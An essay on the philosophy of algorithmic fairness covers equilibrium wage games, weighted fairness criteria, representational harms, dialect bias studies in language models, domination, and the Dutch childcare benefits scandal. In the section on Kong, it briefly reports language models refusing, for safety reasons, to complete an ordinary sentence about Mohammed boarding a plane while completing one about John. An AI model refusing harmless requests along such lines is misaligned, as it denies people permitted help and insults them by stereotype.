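They call an equilibrium *blatantly unfair* to a player if that player's payoff is zero or less, although the same game has another equilibrium in which both players get more than zero. Mira's wage is not blatantly unfair, because she still gains 0.1. But suppose the firm offers every candidate 0.9, and everyone believes that no candidate could get more elsewhere. Each candidate accepts and gets a payoff of −0.1, while the firm gets 1.1. A wage of 1.5 could also be an equilibrium, giving each side 0.5, so the 0.9 wage is blatantly unfair to the candidates.

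It also passes every test:

- Statistical parity holds because every group gets the same offers.
- Separation holds because the offers are also the same among people with the same productivity.
- Individual fairness holds because the distance between two identical offers is zero, which cannot exceed the distance between any two people.
- Counterfactual fairness holds because changing a candidate's race or sex would not change the offer.
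- Sufficiency holds because all the candidates are equally productive, so an offer of 0.9 implies the same productivity in every group.

Sufficiency needs a different proof when candidates differ in productivity, because a single offer to everyone would violate it if one group were more productive on average. Fish and Stark instead assign a different offer to each level of productivity, so the offer identifies the level and group membership adds no information about it. One of those offers can still be the blatantly unfair one.

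The result also rules out two kinds of discrimination that economists recognise. The firm does not dislike any group, and it does not use group membership to guess who is more productive, because everyone is equally productive.

A court that jailed every defendant would satisfy statistical parity and separation, because its detention and error rates would be the same for every group. Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond "Fairness"*, describe a similar gap in research on educational software. Much of this research assumes that a product is beneficial in general and checks only whether its benefits are fairly shared, so a product that held back every pupil equally would pass.

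Another of Fish and Stark's results seems more damaging to the criteria. The firm still offers 0.9, but both sides now know that the market would pay 1.5. Every candidate refuses, takes a job elsewhere and gets 0.5. The firm's rule for making offers is unchanged, but nobody is left in need. A criterion based only on the firm's offers must classify both situations the same way, so it must be wrong about one of them. The unfairness depends on what candidates believe they can do if they refuse.

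### What the game leaves open

A believer in distributive equality could reply that the candidates' only complaint is that they earn too little. Fish and Stark largely accept this. They define blatant unfairness in terms of payoffs, and they say that a rule maximising the smaller share of the surplus would split it evenly and prevent the problem. They expect relational and welfare-based approaches to diverge in more realistic settings, where people do not already agree on one another's needs, but leave that for future work.

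So the game is strong evidence against relying on comparisons between groups, but weak evidence against distributive theories in general. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that standard group criteria assume one particular distributive pattern, equality. Other patterns give priority to the worst off or require that everyone have enough, and the wage of 0.9 could be unjust under either. The firm can pay so little because of how both sides see the candidate's alternatives. This explanation, which the payoffs alone do not include, makes the wage a relational matter.

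The result also depends on where the line between acceptable and unacceptable payoffs is drawn. If the need for a job were worth 1.2 instead of 1, Mira's wage of 1.1 would leave her at −0.1, and her position would become blatantly unfair too. Fish and Stark assume that both sides agree on where the line is, but in actual disputes over pay, the two sides often disagree about this.

The beliefs are an even larger assumption. Fish and Stark prove that whatever single wage the firm offers each candidate, some set of beliefs makes those offers a self-confirming equilibrium. This shows that unfair outcomes are possible, but the model therefore cannot predict when they will occur. The game also happens only once. A real candidate might compare wages with friends or refuse an offer by accident, and either could expose the false belief.

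Fish and Stark answer that if every firm believes a candidate has no alternatives, every firm will make a low offer, and the belief becomes true. That is plausible, but the candidate then no longer has a false belief to correct, and learning the truth about the market would not help.

The model doesn't explain why people would hold such beliefs about some candidates and not others, and its only social groups are labels an auditor might add. Fish and Stark suggest that racial discrimination may often take the form of beliefs about outside options. But people could hold the same beliefs about anyone who lives in a remote town. Whether Mira's low wage reflects a social hierarchy depends on facts outside the game.

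Suppose a firm is the only employer, has fewer jobs than applicants, and can offer each applicant either an even split of the surplus or nothing. Anyone it turns away can get a job only if someone else loses one, so by Fish and Stark's definition for games with many players, no way of handing out all the jobs is blatantly unfair. They call this the natural setting for group fairness, and suggest that changing the market may be the better response. The result depends on the fixed wage, since a monopolist free to pay 0.9 of the surplus could still be blatantly unfair. But even a monopolist that pays well decides alone who works, and the definition does not account for how much applicants depend on that decision.

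### Adding weights and a floor

A designer could give up symmetry on purpose. Write S for the subordinate group and D for the dominant one, and choose a weight λ greater than 1:

Penalty = λ × max(0, FPR of S − FPR of D) + max(0, FPR of D − FPR of S)

With λ = 3, the tool in the first county gets a penalty of 80 points and the tool in the second gets 26.7, so the formula captures the difference that separation could not. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone defend a similar moral standard. According to MINT Lab's *'On the Site of Predictive Justice' published in Nous*, they hold that a model can be criticised for performing differently for systematically disadvantaged groups, regardless of the downstream effects.

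Weighting groups unequally can also make things worse for small groups. Himmelreich and colleagues criticise an earlier proposal that multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population, to allow for the uncertainty of small samples. If a group makes up 1 percent of the data, a gap of 70 percentage points in accuracy then counts as only 0.7 points. If the permitted gap is 1 point, a group that makes up less than 1 percent of the data has essentially no protection, even if the model is wrong about every member. Collecting more data on the group can change the verdict from "fair" to "unfair" even though the model is the same, which gives designers a reason not to collect it.

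Weighting the gap does not help in the hiring game, however, because when every group gets the same low offer, the gap is zero, and so is any multiple of it. That case needs a minimum standard. Himmelreich and colleagues suggest requiring a model to reach some level of performance c for every group, instead of performing equally well for all. Under this standard, an optimist calls the model fair unless the data show that some group falls below c, while a pessimist calls it unfair until the data show that every group is above c.

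The choice between the optimist's version and the pessimist's matters when groups are small. With an accuracy floor of 70 percent and a group of 20 people, the optimist passes a model that is right about 12 of them, because the upper end of the confidence interval is about 78 percent. The pessimist fails a model that is right about 16, because the lower end is about 65 percent. The pessimist's version seems better suited to decisions about jail or medical care, where the people scored would otherwise bear the risk that the model's accuracy is below the floor.

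In the hiring game, the floor would have to apply to what candidates finally receive, because the firm makes the same offers whether candidates end up at −0.1 or at 0.5. An auditor would need to follow candidates after they refused an offer. With that information, a criterion that combined a weight with a floor could handle both the exchanged groups and the uniformly low wage. The objections in this section therefore apply more to the criteria in common use than to formal criteria in general.

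Using a weight or a floor requires someone to decide which group is subordinate, how large the weight should be and how much is enough. No one could rank thousands of subgroups with much confidence. Giving more weight to whoever is worst off would avoid naming groups, but it would not distinguish being badly off from being subordinate. Neither a weight nor a floor would detect the character references that the hiring firm in the second section demanded from group B, or its manager's unused power to overrule any result, because these don't change what an applicant receives.

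## Lowered status and demeaning treatment

Airport body scanners can lower a group's standing even when they barely change who gets what. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, describes scanners trained on images labelled either female or male, which require staff to choose one of the two for each traveller. Whichever they choose, a nonbinary traveller's body often sets off an alert and an unnecessary check. Even if each check takes only a minute and nobody misses a flight, other passengers see staff stop the same kind of person each time, and the people stopped learn that the designers did not have them in mind.

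Kong borrows two terms from Anderson's later work that help describe such cases. In an *esteem hierarchy*, public stereotypes portray a group as deserving contempt or shame. In a *standing hierarchy*, institutions routinely give a group's interests less weight. The scanners are part of a standing hierarchy, because their designers neglected some of the people who have to walk through them. The hiring firm that asked only group B for character references contributed to an esteem hierarchy by implying that its members are less honest.

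### Kong's argument for two kinds of equality

Kong's argument is a reply to Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, whose textbook bases fairness on equality of opportunity. It has five premises:

1. An unfair machine learning system is wrong because it sustains structural inequality, the systematic, institutional and durable arrangements that privilege some groups over others.
2. Structural inequality shows itself in these systems as allocative harms, such as lost jobs or income, and as representational harms, such as stereotypes.
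3. Distributive equality explains why the allocative harms are wrong.
4. It does not explain why the representational harms are wrong, because they are wrong for ranking some people as inferior to others.
5. Relational equality does explain this.

Kong concludes that a theory of fairness needs both kinds of equality.

The premise about structural inequality is too strong. Kong sets aside the case of an insurer that overcharges drivers of red cars, treating it as mainly an economic problem. But a careful driver who pays too much has a complaint against the insurer even if no hierarchy is involved. The argument works with the weaker claim that sustaining structural inequality is one way a system can be unfair.

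The division into allocative and representational harms also does not cover every harm. Kong sorts representational harms into stereotyping, demeaning, erasing and reifying, which means treating a social identity as natural and fixed. In one of Kong's examples, language models from large South Korean companies, when asked to write a story about an unsolved murder involving a Pakistani and a Canadian, consistently made the Pakistani the culprit. A stereotype need not be false to do harm. Most chief executives are men, but software that always draws them as men strengthens the expectation that men hold power. These examples all involve portraying a group or failing to recognise it. The request for character references, discussed in the second section, fits neither the allocative nor the representational category well. This does not weaken Kong's conclusion, since the request is another wrong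 that a theory of distribution has trouble explaining.

Defenders of distributive equality are most likely to reject the claim that it cannot explain representational harms. They could propose distributing respect equally. Kong repeats Young's objection to treating respect as something to distribute, and adds that the demand for equal respect already assumes that people are moral equals.

Many attempts to repair generative models aim for equal numbers, for example by making half the lawyers and half the criminals in generated pictures dark-skinned. Kong argues that if an image generator usually depicts shoplifters as poor South Asian women, replacing them with rich white men distorts reality and does little to improve how South Asian women are portrayed. Removing offensive output can also fail. Kong cites a study in which language models refused, for safety reasons, to finish a sentence about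 Mohammed getting into a plane, but completed one about John with a trip to Hawaii. An auditor could detect this by comparing refusal rates across names, but the comparison would not explain why the refusal is insulting. That depends on what people already suspect of men called Mohammed.

Kong also rejects the simpler view that relational equality is enough by itself, because researchers who reduce one kind of equality to the other tend to neglect the harms specific to the kind they reduce. That is a good reason to consider both, but it does not show that the two are independent. Anderson argues that equal standing alone requires a good deal of material provision.

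### Whether only the later losses matter

A more direct challenge to Kong is that representational harms matter only because of the losses they later cause. Girls who see only male chief executives may not try to become chief executives themselves, and an employer who absorbs a stereotype about a group may hire fewer of its members. If such losses are all that is wrong with a stereotype, distributive equality can explain representational harms after all.

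We can test this by removing the losses. Suppose the firm that demanded character references goes bankrupt the next day, and no one but the firm and the applicants ever hears of the request. The applicants from group B have lost no jobs or wages, but they still seem to have a complaint. A defender of the challenge might count their distress at the request as a loss, but even if the firm had paid them enough to make up for it, the firm would still have owed them an apology.

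A defender of the distributive view could answer that people have learned to object to insults because insults usually come before worse treatment, and that the objection persists even in the rare cases where no worse treatment follows. No hypothetical case can rule this out. But someone could explain away objections to unequal shares the same way, so this answer gives no special support to the distributive view.

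The challenge is more convincing when applied to how serious a representational harm is. A stereotype in a translation program matters more if millions of people see it and some of them let it influence which careers they choose or whom they hire. A regulator with a small budget could reasonably start with the stereotypes that make people lose or miss out on jobs, even if other stereotypes also wrong people.

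### Whether software can demean anyone

Hellman, who developed the idea of compounding injustice, has also proposed a general test for discrimination, under which distinguishing between people is wrong when it demeans some of them. To demean people is to treat them as having less moral worth than others, from a position with enough power or status to put them down. A head teacher who seats pupils by surname demeans nobody, but one who seats Black pupils on the left and white pupils on the right does demean pupils, even if the seats are equally good, because of what racial separation has meant. Whether the seating is demeaning depends on its meaning in that society, so neither the head teacher's intentions nor the pupils' feelings settle the question.

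Software has no low opinion of anyone to express, but this matters less on Hellman's account than it would on others, because people can also demean someone unintentionally. The firm chose its software and put the software's questions to applicants, so the request for references is the firm's own act and has the same meaning whether a clerk or a program makes it. *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?* applies Hellman's test to algorithms on this basis, and grounds the test in the respect that, according to Kant, we owe to every person.

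Hidden patterns are harder to classify as demeaning. A large model may mark down a group's applications without the firm or the applicants being able to see it. Treatment has a public meaning only if somebody could recognise that meaning, and it is unclear what such a pattern expresses before anyone has found it. But if an audit reveals the pattern and the firm carries on as before, the firm shows the group how little it cares about the problem.

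In *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, Kassam and Marino (2022) offer an account that covers hidden patterns. They draw on structural theories of racism, such as the philosopher Charles Mills's, which do not require anyone to have racist beliefs or intentions. They consider the use of an algorithm racially discriminatory if it harms marginalised people in ways that add to racial stratification. This test depends on effects, so it probably would not cover a demeaning request that had no effect. Hellman's test covers that request but is hard to apply to hidden patterns, which suggests using both tests.

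### Performing for a robot

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the textbook, has since come to doubt that fairness criteria address the main harms. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan 2025) uses the example of automated job interviews, in which applicants record answers to preset questions for software to assess, or play a game that measures how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. There is little evidence that these tests predict job performance. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses to the same video, one such product gave the applicant a much higher score.

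Narayanan supposes that the scores show no disparity by race, gender or any other important social division. The software could then pass the kind of bias audit that vendors advertise. Narayanan argues that it would still demean applicants, because their prospects would depend on their "ability to perform for a robot" and to guess which tricks raise their scores. Employers mostly use these interviews for jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the psychologists and software engineers who build the software. Fairness criteria compare only people assessed by the same system, so they miss this difference between how lower-paid and better-paid applicants are treated.

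An auditor could also compare applicants across all of the company's jobs. If all 1,000 applicants for the call centre face the robot and all 50 applicants for engineering jobs meet a person, the gap is obvious. But the company might say that it has no time to meet 1,000 people, and a burden imposed for a good reason is weaker evidence of how the company regards the people who bear it. This defence is stronger if the test is useful. If the balloon game reveals nothing about how well applicants would do the work, the company is wasting the time of people applying for badly paid jobs in a way it would not try with engineers.

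Narayanan offers no survey of applicants, and some may prefer a recording to a nervous half-hour with a stranger. On Hellman's account, that preference would not settle whether the practice demeans them, but it would make it harder to argue that the practice has a demeaning meaning in their society.

### Dialect and the regard of language models

Employers and landlords have begun to use language models to screen applications, so it matters how these models rate different groups. Asking the models directly reveals little. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) instead adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners hear two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave 12 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in African American English or Standardized American English and asked what the writer was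 like. The prompts never mentioned race, and in one version of the experiment the paired texts had the same meaning.

The adjectives that GPT-2 and two other early models linked most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three were among the top five that Americans chose for Black people in studies from 1933 and 1951. Across the models, these covert stereotypes were more negative than any that researchers had recorded in people. When the prompt explicitly mentioned African Americans, GPT-4 and most of the others gave descriptions more positive than any recorded in people. Training on human feedback widened the gap between the covert stereotypes and these explicit descriptions. In hypothetical decisions, the models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and chose the death penalty for them more often.

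Newer models show a similar split. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with yes-or-no questions between January and March 2026. One experiment used 35 short texts, each written in both dialects. The other inserted names typical of different ethnic groups into 211 short biographies.

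| Question | Change in "yes" answers, in percentage points | Models that agreed on the direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| African American English: professional in tone? | −77.4 | 19 of 19 |
| African American English: written by an educated person? | −68.8 | 19 of 19 |
| African American English: hireable? | −30.5 | 19 of 19 |
| African American English: intelligent? | −17.9 | 16 of 19 |
| Black name: hireable? | +3.1 | 19 of 19 |
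| Black name: self-disciplined? | −6.0 | 18 of 19 |

The models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, but less self-disciplined. This comes close to lowered regard without lost opportunity. An audit of hiring recommendations alone would find a small advantage for Black applicants. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors look for most often, but not others.

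The effects of dialect are much larger but need more interpretation. A rating of "unprofessional" may just be an accurate description of the way many employers would see the text. The lower ratings for intelligence are harder to justify, because the content was the same in both versions of the text.

Comparison can make the problem worse, which matters for hiring, where the usual task is to rank people against each other. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, from 1 to 5. The tweets in each pair had the same meaning but were in different dialects. For DeepSeek-V3, the average size of the gap between the dialects, measured in standard deviations, grew by about 52 percent when it rated both tweets together instead of one at a time. They then trained one smaller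 model to give both versions the same score. This narrowed the gap for about half the traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but worked less reliably for side-by-side comparisons.

The way developers train models may be part of the cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, often scored mainstream English higher than African American English.

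The bias varies between kinds of English. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, measured how likely ten openly available models were to apply various adjectives to a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. They compared four kinds of English using 260 sentences. For neighbours, African American English raised the probability of "shady" most, while Nigerian Pidgin raised "foreign" most, by about 135 percent. Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige, made negative adjectives less likely than Standard American English did.

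The average effects were small, only modestly larger than those of trivial facts such as whether someone likes red or blue. Nigerian Pidgin also made positive adjectives more likely, and it raised the likelihood of "loud" and "quiet" by nearly the same amount, so some of its effect may come from models processing Pidgin poorly rather than from bias against its speakers. Abdullah and Orji measured associations, not decisions, and none of these experiments observed a real landlord or employer. A low rating inside a model lowers a person's standing only if someone acts on it or makes it public.

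### When equal treatment is the mistake

One response to such findings is to train or instruct models to treat all groups identically. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that this can also be a mistake. They found that 32 of 37 existing fairness tests for language models rewarded ignoring group differences. But a remark can demean one group and not another, as Hellman's account would predict. In one of their questions, two men visit a lawyer, one with a new briefcase and the other in a wheelchair, and someone assumes one of them could not follow the discussion. The assumption does more harm if it is about the man in the wheelchair, because it then matches a stereotype.

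*Difference awareness* is a model's ability to treat groups differently when the context calls for it. Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions, some about facts or law and others about values. Half the questions in each set call for a distinction between two groups, and half call for equal treatment. Let A be the number of questions on which a model correctly draws a distinction, N the number that call for one, and W the number on which it draws a distinction when it should treat the groups equally. Then:

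Difference awareness = A/N

Contextual awareness = A/(A + W)

Both measures are necessary. A model that picks the right group in 900 of the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, but also distinguishes between groups in 900 questions that don't, scores 0.9 for difference awareness and only 0.5 for contextual awareness.

Two of the ten models tested in late 2024, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, had nearly perfect results on popular fairness tests but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias usually made difference awareness worse, and some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation changed their answer when told to be fair.

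Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*) think that models can recognise when group membership matters but default to equal treatment because it is an easier rule. They asked ten models to decide whether group membership mattered before answering. The table gives results for the three largest or newest models on two sets of questions, one about harmful assumptions and one about affirmative action in various occupations.

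| Model and questions | Difference awareness, asked directly | Difference awareness, in two steps | Overall accuracy, asked directly | Overall accuracy, in two steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, harmful assumptions | 17% | 42% | 57% | 69% |
| GLM-5.1, harmful assumptions | 38% | 64% | 64% | 75% |
| Kimi-K2.6, harmful assumptions | 42% | 50% | 30% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, affirmative action | 77% | 90% | 60% | 52% |
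| GLM-5.1, affirmative action | 12% | 79% | 55% | 71% |
| Kimi-K2.6, affirmative action | 29% | 81% | 62% | 66% |

The two steps clearly helped with harmful assumptions. The evidence on affirmative action is mixed. GPT-5.6 Luna treated group membership as relevant in 97 percent of the questions, when it was supposed to be relevant in half. Its difference awareness rose but its overall accuracy fell, which looks more like a new blanket rule than better judgement of context.

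The "correct" answers on affirmative action are also open to dispute. The test counts it as correct to favour more effort to recruit Black Americans into occupations where they are underrepresented, a policy many people reject. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that users choose the sets of questions that fit their purposes and values. A company that opposes affirmative action could drop those questions and still test whether its model recognises that the same assumption can be more harmful to a man in a wheelchair than to a man with a briefcase.

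## Power over the people who are scored

A welfare agency can use software that demeans nobody and still leave claimants at its mercy. The philosopher Philip Pettit has long studied what is wrong with that position, which he calls domination. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) defines it in terms of *interference*. Someone interferes with your choice by removing an option, replacing it (for instance, by attaching a penalty to it), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. They dominate you in that choice if they can interfere more or less at will. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire workers for their political opinions but lets them speak freely at election time. The employer still dominates the workers, because they can speak freely only as long as the employer allows it.

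Most people have some power of this kind over others, so Pettit adds a threshold. Domination is clearly objectionable when it affects *basic liberties*, the choices people need to flourish in their society, such as communicating, moving house and making contracts. People have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. This protection doesn't have to be absolute and can come partly from social norms.

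Pettit contrasts domination with *subordination*, Niko Kolodny's term for standing as another person's inferior. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, a husband with legal control over his wife can end her subordination by refusing to use or endorse that control. She remains dominated, because he could change his mind. By the same reasoning, a considerate caseworker can spare claimants the experience of inferiority, but freeing them from domination requires enforceable limits on the caseworker's power.

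### Whether ordinary software can dominate

Most writing on digital domination is about platforms such as Google and Uber. Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, extends the charge to AI systems in health care, finance, courts and public administration. The argument has four premises:

1. An agent dominates people by having power to interfere in their basic liberties that they cannot control.
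2. People depend on these sectors to exercise their basic liberties. Someone who doesn't get medical care, for example, may be unable to work.
3. These sectors increasingly depend on AI systems.
4. The people subject to the systems cannot hold them, or those who build and use them, to account.

Maas concludes that such systems dominate all citizens of digital societies, including those who have never received a bad decision.

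The premise about accountability is the most doubtful. Maas supports it partly by pointing out that many AI systems turn inputs into outputs in ways nobody can explain exactly, but this isn't true of every scoring tool. The Public Safety Assessment adds up points for nine published factors, so a defendant can find out how a score was calculated and still have no influence over what the court does with it. Maas also argues that explanation is not enough, since a dictator who explains when and why he will interfere is still a dictator. That argument supports a better version of the premise, which is that people lack the legal power to make anyone respond to their objections.

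Pettit holds that agents must be aware of their power in order to dominate, so it seems a scoring formula cannot dominate anyone. *Freedom in the Digital Age*, a dissertation on AI in sectors such as health care, concentrates on developers and traces their domination of users to the distribution of decision-making power, the technical limits of the systems, and wider social structures. In a court or a benefits office, however, officials may have more power over any particular person than the developer does. For example, a judge can single out a defendant, which a company that sold a fixed formula years ago cannot do.

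The conclusion about all citizens is too sweeping unless it allows for large differences of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theorists generally accept such differences. A patient who can complain to a regulator or go to another hospital is much less exposed than a claimant whose rent depends on one office.

### What makes power accountable

Suppose a benefits office stops a woman's rent support because she has a high fraud score. If the office gives its reasons, she may learn that its records wrongly list her at two addresses, but she still can't pay the rent. She also needs an appeal to someone independent who can overturn the decision before her landlord evicts her. The office has to correct the record too, or the same mistake will raise her score again next month. Ideally it would also look for other claimants with the same error.

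Reasons, appeals and corrections limit what Pettit calls *discriminatory power*, the power to deal with individuals as officials please without treating like cases alike. They do much less to limit *discretionary power*, the power to choose the rules that apply to everyone. The office could lower its cutoff for investigation from 8 to 6, and every claimant with a score of 7 would lose their rent support without any rule being broken. To limit this power, Pettit relies on elections and on people's ability to challenge the government in court, in the media and on the streets. These controls are good enough when people who lose out have reason to think it was just "tough luck", and not necessarily the result of officials' hostility or indifference.

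Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, gives a different account of power but makes a similar demand. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options, beliefs or desires, and thinks its justification depends on what it is for, how its holders use it, and who has a right to it. He focuses mainly on algorithmic intermediaries, such as search engines and social media, which shape how people deal with each other, and he explicitly excludes models that advise judges on bail from this category. But he applies the same tests to all power, and most strictly to governing, which means settling, implementing and enforcing the norms of an institution or community.

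The test that is easiest to overlook is whether those who hold power have a right to it. In Lazar's view, the board that reviews Facebook's content decisions often reaches reasonable conclusions by impeccable procedures, but it has no authority to govern because the company created it unilaterally. A county could fail the same test by using a cutoff that a vendor chose and no public body approved, even if it detained only dangerous defendants and gave each a proper hearing.

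Lazar avoids Pettit's idea of freedom because he thinks that it combines several concerns and that eliminating every possibility of domination is neither possible nor desirable. He prefers to ask separately about the risk of wrongful interference, relational equality, and whether a community controls the structures it lives under. The answers can differ, since the hiring manager from the second section may pose little risk to applicants even though they have no way to hold the manager to account.

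In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), Lazar argues that those who govern with algorithms owe explanations to the political community as a whole, setting aside whether individuals have a right to explanation. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), these explanations would have to show that the training data are appropriate evidence and that the system makes the right decisions for the right reasons. A public body with access to all the files could discover that the error affecting the woman with two addresses also affected a thousand other people, which she could never discover alone.

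Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, offer two arguments for democratic control of AI that don't depend on results. They avoid relying on the common argument that democratic control would lead to better decisions because it fails wherever experts would do better alone. Their first argument appeals to evidence that people care about relational features of decision procedures, and their second to Iris Marion Young's view that injustice consists mainly of domination and oppression. Naudts (2024), in *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*, explains that for Young, domination denies people *self-determination*, an effective chance to take part in the procedures and institutions that govern their lives. On this view, claimants are entitled to a say in the fraud rules even if the office would have adopted the same rules without them.

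Young's argument seems stronger, because people who have never had a say may have learned not to expect one. But Wielinga and Buijsman consider the worry that participation exploits disadvantaged people by relying on them for knowledge of their own situation. Maas adds that developers can ignore what participants tell them. Citizens therefore need "participation teeth", Maas's term for legal rights that force developers and agencies to take their views into account.

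### Who chooses the objective

A say in the rules should include a say in what an algorithm is trying to achieve. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, show how standard fairness criteria leave this out. Let W be 1 if a firm hires someone and 0 if it doesn't, let M be the person's productivity, and let c be the wage. The firm maximises

E[W × (M − c)]

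by hiring everyone whose expected productivity is higher than the wage. Kasy and Abebe focus on *predictive parity*, a relative of sufficiency, which here requires that the people hired from each group are equally productive on average:

E[M | W = 1, a] = E[M | W = 1, b].

If M is either 0 or 1 and the firm predicts it perfectly, parity holds automatically, as sufficiency did for Green's perfect risk score. A firm that pursues profit without making mistakes therefore counts as fair by definition. The criterion can help detect prejudice or poor prediction, but it can't show whether firms should choose whom to hire based on profit.

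Kasy and Abebe's first alternative is to examine how a system changes what people end up with. In one of their examples, each group has one productive and one unproductive worker. Members of group A start with 1 unit of income, members of group B start with 0, and a job adds 1. Without a subsidy, the firm hires only the productive worker from each group. If it receives a subsidy for hiring from B, it hires both members of B.

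| | With the subsidy | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final income: productive worker in A | 2 | 2 |
| Final income: unproductive worker in A | 1 | 1 |
| Final income: productive worker in B | 1 | 1 |
| Final income: unproductive worker in B | 1 | 0 |
| Average productivity of those hired from A | 1 | 1 |
| Average productivity of those hired from B | 0.5 | 1 |
| Variance of final income | 0.19 | 0.50 |

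Ending the subsidy achieves predictive parity by taking a job away from someone who then has nothing. The example shows that a change can satisfy a fairness criterion while increasing inequality. It doesn't show that the subsidy is good policy, because it leaves out what the subsidy costs and who pays for it.

They found a similar conflict in the COMPAS data. Lowering every Black defendant's score by one point and raising every white defendant's by one would widen the racial gap in reoffending rates among those scoring above 4 from 4 percentage points to 12. But by their estimate, it would cut the racial gap in average jail time from about 23 days to 12. With perfect scores, the gap in reoffending among those flagged would vanish, but the gap in jail time would stay at about 23 days. These estimates assume that defendants with the same recorded features do not differ in other ways that affect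 both their scores and their time in jail, which they call a strong assumption.

Their second alternative concerns power. They work backwards from a rule to the *welfare weights* that would justify it, meaning how much the rule must value a gain to each person. If help costs c, a rule that maximises weighted welfare helps people with features x when

weight(x) × expected gain(x) > c.

Suppose help costs 10 units and would benefit one patient by 20 and another by 50. A hospital that helps only the first patient must weight that patient's benefit above 10/20 = 0.5 and the other's below 10/50 = 0.2. It therefore values each unit of benefit to the first patient more than two and a half times as much, even if nobody there meant to. The hospital that selected patients by predicted cost may have similarly given less weight to benefits for its sicker patients, if they had more to gain.

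Kasy and Abebe describe these weights as one measure of people's effective social power. The weights can't measure power in Pettit's sense, because a benevolent master might give a slave's welfare a great deal of weight and the slave would still have no power. They show whose interests a rule serves. Kasy and Abebe come closer to addressing domination when they ask who controls the data and who chooses the objective.

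### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and drove many of them into debt. The state paid childcare benefit in advance and settled the exact amount afterwards. In 2013, after news that a Bulgarian gang had committed benefits fraud, politicians demanded tougher checks. The tax authority began using a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials had no information about why an application had scored high.

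A review could ruin a family financially. If parents had not paid their full share of the costs, or a signature was missing, the authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and officials refused instalment plans to parents they accused of intent or gross negligence. Parents had a legal right to object and to go to court, but this often did little to help them. Officials responded slowly and withheld documents, and the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

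The National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority in 2017 for its harsh treatment of 232 families. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found the use of nationality in the risk model unlawful and discriminatory, and the following year it imposed a fine of €2.75 million for this and related violations. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It held ministers, parliament and the courts responsible as well as the tax authority, and the government resigned a month later.

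The government promised each recognised victim at least €30,000. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000. By 2025, nearly 70,000 parents had applied for compensation and officials had recognised roughly 40,000 as victims. Many of those victims were still waiting for a decision on their further losses.

The model helped choose whom to investigate, and its selections were discriminatory. An audit comparing how often it flagged citizens and non-citizens could have exposed that. But the model didn't set the repayments. If the authority had removed nationality and reviewed just as many families, the same repayment rule would have ruined a different mix of people. Some victims also came to the authority's attention without the model, such as the 232 families who were under investigation because a fraud team suspected their childcare agency.

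Officials and judges read the law in a way that turned small mistakes into enormous debts, and the administration made those debts very hard to contest. Elections didn't prevent this, since an elected parliament had passed the law and pressed for stricter enforcement. Much of the eventual correction came because parents, lawyers, journalists and a few persistent members of parliament forced the authority to answer. The case supports Pettit's view that democratic control requires both elections and ways for individuals to challenge decisions.

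### Replacing the border officer

Visa applicants have even less control, because they usually have no vote in the country that judges them. In *Dehumanising Borders*, Branford (2026) asks whether software could make this relation more equal. Branford sees it as a relation between migrants and the citizens on whose behalf the border operates, with officers as intermediaries. Many border systems set different requirements for different nationalities, apply them rigidly and reject people with stock explanations. Figures from 2018 show that Germany rejected about 22 percent of African visa applicants and 2 percent of North Americans and Australians. These figures alone don't prove unequal treatment, since the applications may have differed.

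Branford first sets out why software might help. It doesn't get tired, so it could consider more of each applicant's circumstances, apply the same criteria to everyone and give reasons specific to each case. Rich countries could also share it with poorer ones that cannot afford more officers.

Branford then objects that software deals with a reduced, data-based version of a person, and that someone who has overcome great obstacles to reach a border deserves a human being's attention. Branford argues that even unbiased software cannot recognise anyone as a moral equal, so a state that hands decisions over to it replaces an unequal relation with something that isn't a relation of the relevant kind. Branford compares this to feudal lords rolling dice to decide their serfs' fate.

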